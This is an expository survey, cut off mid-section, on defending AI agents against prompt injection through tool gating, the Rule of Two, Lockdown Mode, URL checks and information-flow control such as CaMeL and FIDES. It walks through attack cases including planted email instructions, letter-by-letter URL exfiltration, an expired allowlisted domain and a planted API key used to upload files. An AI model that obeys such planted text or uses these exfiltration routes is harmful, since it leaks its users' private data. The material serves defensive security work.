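1. The developer describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its risk. A risky tool also needs an authorisation fact. "Send email", for instance, needs "recipient confirmed".
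2. The software searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the facts already established to the user's goal, and picks the one with the lowest score.
3. The model sees only the next tools in that sequence, without any risky tool that lacks its authorisation.
4. If no tools remain, the model sees the lowest-risk tool that could supply the missing authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can supply it, the software asks for outside help.

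In the experiments, the score was:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The search scores each sequence of steps as the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, and picks the lowest score. A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how strongly the search avoids risk. At the default λ = 2, one high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the search picks three low-risk steps, which score 3. At λ = 0, it would pick the high-risk step, which would score 1.

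If the user asks for a summary of Dana's email, the assistant is never given the tool for sending email. If the user asks it to send a reply, it gets the tool only after the recipient has been confirmed.

The test used a simulated agent that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. When the software showed only the tools needed next but did not account for risk, 25% succeeded. With the full method, no attacks succeeded and the agent still completed every task. Seven real language models showed the same drop from 25% to zero. However, when λ was poorly chosen, at 0.5, the agent failed half of the tasks that required an authorised action.

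These results show that the rules work as designed, but they are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, tools and attacks themselves, and the 25% figure reflects the share of tasks they built with a dangerous shortcut. The benchmark supplied each goal as a list of facts, which a real system would have to derive from the user's sentence. When attackers could forge the authorisation facts, their success rate returned to 25%. The method also does not protect a tool after it is authorised. Once the assistant is allowed to reply to Dana, planted text in Dana's email could still change what the reply contains.

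### Planning the permissions from the user's request

An intent graph is a plan of the tools and steps a request should need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) has a language model write this plan once, from the user's request and the full list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. A planted instruction therefore cannot add a tool to the plan. The plan can also restrict arguments, such as the recipient of an email, and require one step to come before another. Ordinary code then checks every call against the plan. It blocks tools that are missing from the plan or called too early, and flags calls whose arguments break a restriction.

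In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent obeyed it. The plan for this task contains only calendar and contact lookups, so the check would have allowed those and blocked the email.

Shavit replayed logs of an older GPT-4o agent on 76 tasks. The full check reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged or blocked at least one call in 40.4% of ordinary tasks. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection. By itself, it reduced attack success to 10.2% and blocked 16.2% of ordinary tasks. These blocks are hard to avoid because, in about 15% of ordinary tasks, the plan left out a tool that the agent had used.

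A simpler version of the check dropped the rules about order and exempted tools that only read the user's own data. It blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks. Attackers reached the harmful step in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 2.0% under the full check.

| Method | Test | Attack success | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo, live GPT-4o agent | 24.3% → 2.3% | Completed 77.1% instead of 71.1% |
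| Risk-aware causal gating | Its developers' own benchmark, simulated agent | 100% → 0% | Completed all of them |
| Intent graph, full check | AgentDojo, replayed GPT-4o logs | 45.7% → 3.3% | Flagged or blocked a call in 40.4% |
| Intent graph, leaner check | AgentDojo, replayed GPT-4o logs | 45.7% → 4.3% at the harmful step | Flagged or blocked a call in 25.4% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differ. A replay assumes that a blocked agent gives up, but the agent might have found another way to reach the attacker's goal or finish the user's task. A replay can therefore overstate both security and the number of user tasks that the restrictions prevent.

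AgentDojo includes a much simpler defence, in which a language model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. In Shavit's analysis, this filter reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with it and 67.1% without it. Betser and colleagues, however, found that completed tasks fell from 71.1% to 62.8% with the same defence. Designers should try this filter first and add a more elaborate system only if that system does better on their own tasks.

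The AgentDojo results also come from agents that are easier to fool than newer ones. In Shavit's small live test of GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded, even without a defence. The attacks followed a fixed, well-known pattern, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein wrote qmail, a mail server that more than a million machines were running by 2007. In his retrospective *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argued that removing permissions may limit the damage from a flaw but almost never fixes it, and draws effort away from work that would fix it.

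His example is a helper program in Netscape, an early web browser, that looked up the network addresses of websites. The helper did not need the user's disk, and researchers had confined it so that it could not read the disk. It later turned out to have a flaw that let an attacker take it over, falsify the addresses of other sites and steal the user's web connections, all without access to the disk.

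Bernstein preferred to reduce the amount of trusted code, meaning code that could violate the user's security requirements if it misbehaved. Suppose a program extracts the sender's address from an email, and can read only that email and output only one address. An attacker who takes over the program can choose the address, but whoever wrote the email could do that anyway, so flaws in the program don't affect security. Flaws do matter in a program that handles several people's messages, because a flaw could let the sender of one message steal or alter the others.

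The objection applies strongly to agents. An email assistant that can only read the inbox and save drafts has few permissions, but the model reads everyone's messages together, so a stranger's email could make it leave a bank's fraud warning out of the morning summary or put the wrong account number in a draft to a supplier. Removing more tools would not prevent either error. The designer could follow Bernstein's approach by running the model separately on each message, without tools, and having ordinary code list the summaries side by side. A planted instruction could falsify only the summary of the email that contained it. This works for summaries but not for requests that require comparing messages, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone.

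Bernstein credited qmail's security record to its small number of bugs and said that minimising privilege had not helped at all. His remedy does not transfer to language models, because nobody can yet remove a model's susceptibility to planted instructions the way a programmer fixes a bug. Limiting the damage therefore does not distract anyone from an available fix, and it can be worthwhile even when a fix exists. *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a reply to Bernstein, contrasts an attacker who crashes an online shop with one who steals its customers' names, addresses and credit cards.

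OpenSSH comes close to satisfying both views. Before login, each unprivileged process serves one visitor and cannot read the machine's files, so a visitor who takes over the process gains little beyond control of their own connection. Removing permissions works best when it also separates one person's data from another's.

### Tools that bring removed actions back

A shell tool runs whatever command the model writes, so an assistant with a shell may still be able to send or delete mail after the designer has removed the mail tools. Risk-aware causal gating guarantees only that the model cannot call a hidden tool, which gives little protection if a visible tool can do the same thing.

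The designer therefore has to remove the underlying permission as well as the tool. OpenSSH's unprivileged process cannot read the secret key because the operating system blocks access to it. If the email assistant's credentials allow only reading, a shell command cannot use them to send mail as the user. The shell could still upload the inbox to an attacker's website unless the designer also limits its network access.

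An agent that controls a browser can also send email without an email tool, by clicking "Send" while the user is logged in to webmail. Christodorescu and colleagues write that rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense, because the same click can be harmless on one page and serious on another. They describe a system called ceLLMate, which instead checks the web requests produced by clicks, because a request to send a message looks different from a request to open one. The system relies on information from each website's developers, and working out the right rules from a user's request remains an open problem.

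A tool that only fetches web pages can still undo much of the protection. AgenTRIM labels this tool low-risk by default, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used it by telling the agent to visit a particular website. About half of those attempts worked. In Shavit's test, attack success at the harmful step stayed at 2.0% when tools that read the user's own data were exempt from the full check, but rose to 5.8% when the web tool was also exempt, because a web address can carry private data out.

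For a request that involves only the inbox, the designer can remove the web tool. But if the user asks the assistant to compare an emailed invoice with the prices on the supplier's website, the task needs both tools, so the designer has to limit how the assistant combines them.

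## Keeping untrusted input, private data and outside effects apart

To compare an emailed invoice with the prices on a supplier's website, the email assistant has to read text that strangers wrote, see private mail and send requests to the web. An attacker needs all three to steal the user's mail, so a designer can prevent the theft by removing any one of them and can be less strict about the other two. Browser developers had a similar rule years before anyone applied one to agents.

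### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The rule in Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which dates from 2019, is that a piece of code may have at most two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input. Input counts as untrustworthy if it comes from an unverified source, or if its format is so complicated that the code reading it may well contain errors.
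- Its programming language is unsafe. In C and C++, for example, a small error can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory and take control of it.
- It runs with high privilege, such as the power to do anything the computer's user can do.

As of March 2019, memory errors were the obvious cause of all but about five of the 130 public critical bugs in the Chromium browser.

Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that combines all three of untrusted input, an unsafe language and running outside a sandbox. The developer may choose which one to remove. They can accept input only from a source whose identity Chromium can verify cryptographically, rewrite the code in a safe language such as Rust, or run it in a sandbox, which limits the files, credentials and network it can reach.

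Chromium's handling of PNG images shows how this lets unsafe code stay in use. PNG is a complicated format, and attackers have exploited memory errors in the C code that decodes it. A sandboxed process can run that code and turn the image into a plain grid of pixels. The privileged part of the browser then receives only the pixels, which are simple enough to read safely. A malicious image might still take over the decoder, but the attacker would control a process with very few permissions.

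Chromium's developers also accept some risks that the sandbox does not remove. The code that unpacks messages between processes is written in C++ and runs at high privilege, although the messages may come from a compromised process. The developers keep it because they need its speed, and because it is small and easy to test with large numbers of malformed messages. They also acknowledge that some existing code breaks the rule. On Windows, the process that handles network traffic, which they call "the doom zone", has all three properties and does not run in a sandbox by default. They concede that the rule prevents colleagues from shipping some features. Their first priority is to avoid new violations while they work through the old ones.

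The language model in an agent corresponds to the unsafe code, and no safe version exists to replace it. The equivalent rules for agents therefore assume that the model is unsafe and divide privilege into what the agent can see and what it can affect.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant's inbox tool alone gives it the first two.

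Removing either of the first two capabilities would leave the assistant able to do little, so the designer has to restrict the third. Willison (2025) considers the third generally the easiest to remove. Removing it still takes care, because even a link that the user clicks can send data out.

Companies promptly fixed almost all the attacks on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route the attack had used to send data out. Users who combine tools from several developers have no company to do this for them, and even a single package of tools can supply all three capabilities. For example, a package for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

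The alternative is to keep all three capabilities and rely on detecting attacks. Willison rejects this because a filter that stops 95% of attacks still lets a persistent attacker use the other 5%. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes stronger evidence from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12.

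Newer models are harder to fool. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. None of about 6,000 attempts worked. Willison was impressed, but still advised against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. The test was also easier than everyday use in one respect, because Irarrázaval had told the model never to run commands, reveal credentials or send data out in response to an email, whereas a working assistant often has to act on what an email asks.

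The trifecta addresses only data theft. If the designer removes "send email" and "fetch web page" but keeps "delete email", the assistant no longer has all three capabilities, but a stranger's message could still make it delete the user's emails.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines Willison's idea with Chromium's and covers damage as well as theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

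- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

Deleting a message counts as changing state, so an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can delete the user's messages has all three properties, even if it cannot send anything out.

Meta's main example is also an email assistant, and Meta describes three designs that would stop a spam message from making the assistant forward private mail.

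| Property removed | Meta's design | Effect on the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | Processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Cannot summarise a stranger's question about an invoice |
| B, private data | Has no access to sensitive data or systems | Needs a separate mailbox with nothing private in it |
| C, outside effects | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Can read everything, but the user sends most replies |

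The first design is weaker than it looks, because attackers can forge a sender's address or take over a friend's account, and an honest friend may forward a message that a stranger wrote. The second design suits a public enquiries address better than a personal inbox. Only the third design keeps most of the assistant's value for someone who wants a summary of all the morning's mail.

Other agents can more easily give up a different property. Meta suggests that a web research assistant could run in a sandboxed browser not logged in to any of the user's accounts, which keeps most private data out of its reach. A coding agent that changes a company's live systems needs both access to sensitive systems (B) and the ability to change them (C), so Meta would filter what the agent reads by author.

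An agent may also change from one pair of properties to another during a session, provided that no attack can pass through all three. Meta's example is an agent that starts with access to the internet and later makes a one-way switch to internal systems, with communication disabled. The invoice comparison could work the same way:

1. The user types the address of the supplier's price list. The assistant fetches the page while it has no access to the mailbox.
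2. Ordinary software turns off the web tool and every other way to send data out or change anything outside the session.
3. The assistant opens the invoice and compares the prices.

The price list may contain a planted instruction, which the model can still see in the third step. That instruction could make the comparison wrong, but it could not get the invoice sent to anyone. Switching off the web tool has to be irreversible for the rest of the session, because planted text could otherwise make the model turn it back on. The assistant also has to fetch the price list before it reads the mail, because any web address it requests afterwards could contain private information. This plan therefore fails if the only link to the price list is inside the invoice.

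If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check. Starting a new session avoids this requirement because the model begins with an empty context, but only if nothing harmful carries over. In *Agents Rule of Two*, a set of notes on the rule, the security researcher mbgsec (2025) asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and suggests that it should for agents that keep a permanent notepad. Otherwise a stranger's instruction could enter the notepad in one session and reach the model in the next, when the agent has different permissions.

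### Objections to the Rule of Two

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison welcomed the rule at first, but then objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Suppose a company's assistant answers strangers' questions from a public address and has no access to customer records. A planted instruction could make it send fraudulent payment requests in the company's name. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

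Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered in a comment reproduced by Glama (2025) that B was meant to cover any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with systems, but only those that do not matter to its user's security, such as systems in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

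On this reading, the company's mail account is itself a sensitive system because recipients trust the name on it, so the enquiries assistant has all three properties. This accounts for Willison's example but makes the rule harder to apply, because the designer has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting the properties. Someone who thinks of B as "private data" will miscount. C needs a similar judgement, since saving a draft literally changes state but does little harm if the draft is unsent and only the user sees it.

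Meta lists several dangers that the rule does not address, including an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions and false information in its answers. An agent can also follow the rule and still be unsafe if the person supervising it approves every request without checking. Meta expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

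### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is a version of the third design, in which the agent may read private and untrusted text but has few ways to send anything out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to receive it in June. Its main restrictions are deterministic.

According to the help page OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has these effects:

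- Web browsing uses only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds. Reading one sends no request to the website.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary responses or retrieve them from the web.
- Deep research, which runs long web investigations, is off, and so is agent mode.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, although users can still upload their own.

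These limits make ChatGPT less useful. A cached price list may be out of date, for example, and search results may be missing.

Planted instructions can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode through a cached page or an uploaded file, and they can change its answer. If an invoice contains a hidden line telling ChatGPT to report that all the prices are correct, ChatGPT may wrongly assure the user that they are. OpenAI has accepted the risk of some wrong answers to concentrate on preventing data theft. This is reasonable for someone whose main worry is a leak of confidential files, but it gives little protection to someone who is about to pay the invoice.

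#### Which app actions can stay on

ChatGPT can connect to outside apps such as mail and document stores. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that writes something, where these conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available, and OpenAI provides a ranking to guide them. The last column applies this ranking to a mail system.

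| OpenAI's rating | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Any reading or writing by an untrusted app | An unknown developer's inbox organiser |
| High risk | Writing in a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | Sending an email |
| Medium risk | Writing in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Saving a draft |
| Medium risk, but lower than writing | Reading from a trusted app | Reading the inbox |
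| Medium risk | Searching an index that administrators manage | Searching a stored copy of company mail |

How a write action ranks depends on who can see the result. A comment in a shared document can expose private data to everyone with access to the document, so an administrator has to know who they are. Reading ranks lower because it creates nothing for an outsider to see, but it still supplies the private data an attacker wants.

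Administrators can easily misjudge who will see a result, because a message sent only to the user can still leak data to outsiders when it is displayed. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026, Willison described an attack in which such a message contained images from an outside website. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the images, and those requests could give the attacker links for downloading the user's files.

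#### Who needs it

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and told most users that it was "not necessary". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the protection is worth the lost features for people who face a higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. Their expected loss is higher because they are more likely to face a determined attacker and have more to lose.

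Willison praised the design but concluded from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. This is compatible with OpenAI's advice, since most people never face such an attempt. But an attacker can email the same planted text to thousands of people with almost no extra effort, so being unimportant protects an ordinary user less than it would against an attack that takes a skilled person a week.

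Data can still leak when Lockdown Mode is on. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own controls. A developer can give Codex internet access and restrict it to an allowlist of domains and certain kinds of request, and OpenAI marks this option "Elevated Risk". Users who assume that Lockdown Mode covers Codex could overestimate how well their source code is protected. Users with personal accounts can also turn the setting off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

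### Safe Url

Most ChatGPT users keep live browsing, so OpenAI needs a way to allow web requests without leaking private data in their URLs. A URL can reveal something about the user even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's help page on links gives the example of a car search link that may help the user find a car but also reveals to the search service that the user lives in London.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why allowing only well-known websites is not a sufficient defence. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. Tenable (2025) used such redirects to get past an earlier version of OpenAI's check, which always trusted addresses at Microsoft's search engine Bing, whose result links forward visitors to other sites. Second, a strict list would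 produce frequent warnings, which teach people to click through without reading them.

Safe Url instead checks the exact address:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the record.
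3. If the address is there, ChatGPT opens it. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning first.

An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. If a stranger's email tells ChatGPT to add the user's bank balance to a link, the crawler has almost certainly never found the resulting address. A link to a published news article passes the check without interrupting the user.

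The check makes theft slower but does not rule it out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a method that still works in principle. An attacker publishes one page for each letter and digit, waits for the crawler to record them, and plants instructions to visit them in an order that spells out a secret. Every address is public, but the order of the visits is private. The amount that each visit can reveal depends on the number of pages:

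information per visit, in bits ≤ log₂(number of pages to choose from)

If the attacker sets up ten pages, one for each digit, the agent can reveal a six-digit code in six visits, or in two if there are a thousand pages, one for each three-digit combination. Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in one session. The attacker would then need a separate set of ten pages for each position in the code, or 60 pages in total. Short secrets such as passwords and login codes could still leak.

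Even a good check protects only the software that uses it. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, and the company added its first protection that December but left it out of the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone. Rehberger still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may build new features without it. OpenAI does not present Safe Url as protection against misleading or harmful content on the pages that ChatGPT opens.

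### How closed exits reopen

Anthropic used a different rule for Claude's page-fetching tool, which let Claude open only an exact address that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned. A planted instruction to build a new address and visit it would fail. Even so, when Anthropic first offered the tool to developers, it warned them against using it where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data, as Willison (2025) reported.

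The rule had an exception, because Claude could also open links that it found on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how to exploit this (Willison, 2026). Paul built a website that claimed to need the visitor's name and offered a separate link for each letter. Claude knew about the user from earlier conversations, and it revealed the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches, which also makes ordinary browsing less convenient.

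The exception let the attacker decide which addresses were permitted. Under Safe Url, an attacker who wants to spell out a secret has to publish the pages and wait for OpenAI's crawler to find them. Paul's site, by contrast, could supply new links at every step. dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that the tool could not submit forms or write anything, yet Claude sent information out with every link it followed.

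An allowlist can also fail when nobody has changed the rule or the software. Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce agents answer employees' questions about those records. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack that researchers at the security company Noma had found. The researchers put instructions in the description field of a public form on which potential customers leave their details. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent looked up other customers' details and put them into the address of an image.

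Salesforce let its pages load images only from listed domains, which should have blocked the request. But one domain on the list had expired and was available for about $5. The researchers bought it and received the customer data in their server's logs (Willison, 2025). Salesforce recovered the domain, corrected the list and added a second control that prevents its agents from producing links to untrusted addresses.

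An article published by O'Reilly uses this case to argue that companies should worry less about detecting planted text and more about checking actions with ordinary code. The general argument is sound, but Salesforce already had such a check. The software applied it exactly as written, but the list it used was out of date. The protection a deterministic limit provides depends on the accuracy of the facts people put into it.

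Even an accurate list of permitted domains does not control who receives the data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. Willison (2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor exploited this. It planted instructions containing the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to Anthropic's domain, where the attacker could collect them. The attack on Superhuman worked for a similar reason, since anyone can create a form on Google's domain. Yet Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives that same Google domain as its example of a trusted address. This does not show that Salesforce's product has the same flaw, but an administrator should find out what data strangers can receive through a domain before adding it.

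Someone therefore has to maintain the list. For each entry, they need to know who controls the domain, whether it forwards requests elsewhere, and whether an outsider with an account there could collect data. They should recheck these answers periodically, since they can change, and remove any entry that no current task uses.

Even a well-maintained list of permitted recipients cannot stop the email assistant from leaking some private data. When the user asks for a reply to a supplier, the supplier's address has to be allowed, but the supplier's message is also untrusted text. If someone has taken over the supplier's account and planted a request for the user's latest bank statement, the assistant could include the statement in its reply and send it to a permitted address. To prevent that, the software has to track where the contents of the reply came from as well as check where the reply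 is going.

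## Tracking where data came from before it reaches a critical action

Information-flow control can stop the email assistant from sending the user's bank statement to a supplier whose account an attacker has taken over. Ordinary software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along when a program or model combines data, and checks them before a critical action.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

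Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. One part records whether the data is trusted or whether an attacker could have written it. The other lists who may read it. If the assistant derives a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, the software gives *z* the combined label:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The operation ⊔, called a join, keeps the stricter setting for each part. The new value is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and only people who may read both may read *z*. In the supplier example, this gives:

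| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | User, supplier |
| Balance from the bank statement | Trusted | User, bank |
| Reply written from both | Untrusted | User |

Before the assistant uses a tool, the software compares the labels with a policy. Two rules cover most cases:

- **Trusted action:** the software allows a critical call only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. It can apply the same test to particular arguments, such as an email's recipient.
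- **Permitted flow:** the software allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

A reply that contains the balance breaks both rules. A reply written from the supplier's email alone satisfies permitted flow, because the supplier is allowed to read that email. The planted text could still affect the reply's wording, so permitted flow limits what an injection can leak but does not prevent the injection.

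Anything a model reads could influence anything it writes, so after the assistant reads even one stranger's email, the software has to treat everything the assistant writes as untrusted. The trusted-action rule then blocks every later attempt to send or delete mail. A useful system therefore has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presents CaMeL, a system that does this with two models. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal, in which a privileged model chooses the actions but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

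Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw in the original idea that the DeepMind paper identified. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan is still correct, but the document goes to the attacker. CaMeL adds labels to catch this.

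Suppose the email assistant's user asks it to draft a query about the total on invoice 1042 and send it to the billing address on the supplier's contact page. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result with a label that records the result's sources and permitted readers. The privileged model does not see the results.
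3. When the plan needs something from a text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a specified form, such as an email address. That value keeps the label of the text it came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and its labels and either allows or denies it.

The plan might look like this, where `contact_page` stands for the web address that the user supplied:

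```
page    = fetch_web_page(contact_page)
invoice = read_inbox("invoice 1042")
address = quarantined_model("Find the billing address", page)
query   = quarantined_model("Write a query about the total", invoice)
save_draft(body=query)
send_email(to=address, body=query)
```

The interpreter allows the draft. The query is untrusted because it came from the supplier's invoice, but a designer can accept untrusted text in a draft that only the user will see. The interpreter stops the last line because the policy for sending requires a trusted recipient and `address` came from a web page. It can then ask the user to confirm the address. It would stop the message even if the page were genuine, because a correct address and an attacker's address from the same page have the same label. If the user had typed the address, the interpreter would send the message without asking.

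A planted instruction on the contact page can change the value of `address`, but it cannot add a line to the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, gives a similar example. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the address keeps the email's untrusted label. Text planted in that email cannot change the subject or body of the message the agent sends.

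### How FIDES differs

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan before the system reads any email. This works for the invoice query but not for a request such as "deal with whatever Dana asks for". FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Its planner receives trusted results directly, and the software hides a result behind a variable name only if the result would make the conversation's label stricter.

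The planner may open a hidden value when it needs to know what the value contains. The conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy restricts what the planner can do afterwards.

FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a very short answer. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner has the quarantined model check the emails and output only "yes" or "no", then reads the hidden variable that holds the answer. If the answer is "yes", the planner has the quarantined model extract the event's details into another hidden variable and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

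The label records the answer's type as well as its source. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. An attacker can still cause an unwanted calendar event by sending a fake meeting request, so this exception suits actions that the user can easily undo.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks were also used to test tool restrictions, is the usual benchmark for these systems. It plants instructions in the data an agent reads, then checks the simulated mailbox, bank account or other environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

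#### In 2025

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks.

Costa and colleagues published results for each part of the benchmark, using GPT-4o. The percentages are ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

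| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent stopped every attack but left it unable to do most of the Slack tasks. Hiding untrusted results restored some of the lost ability but was not enough protection by itself, since 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES when the policy checks were turned off.

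On travel tasks, where GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks. FIDES's score on those tasks rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. Some banking failures were intended. For example, the agent fails a task that tells it to read a bill and pay it, because the policy does not let a file from outside determine a payment.

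The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues examined by hand and considered misjudged. AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the call. It also has no trust labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Someone designing a real system does not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

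#### In 2026

CaMeL's usefulness depends heavily on the model that writes the plan. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the plan did not do what the user wanted, and the policies blocked at least 17. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, and it completed 48% of tasks.

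*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that loses much less usefulness. The paper reports that the system reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. A strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve stopped about the same share of attacks but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

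Many current models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two models from that year resisted all 20 attacks on banking tasks without any defence. Adding a strict allowlist reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. The allowlist also blocked seven calls that the attacks had induced, so the planted text still had some influence on the models.

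Attackers can still get past defences by adapting their attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions. The filter stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but 8.2% of the attacks adapted by the researchers' software succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks, in which all 13 leading models sometimes obeyed planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Stopping AgentDojo's standard attack on a current model is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and the defence's effect on ordinary work may matter more when choosing between systems.

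### Letting low-risk calls run without approval

Tests of label-based systems usually count a blocked call as a failure and compare the result with that of an unrestricted agent. Companies seldom run important agents without restrictions. Many agents ask a person to confirm each consequential action, which takes up the person's time. If labels show that an action is safe from injection, the software can skip the confirmation.

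Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures of this benefit:

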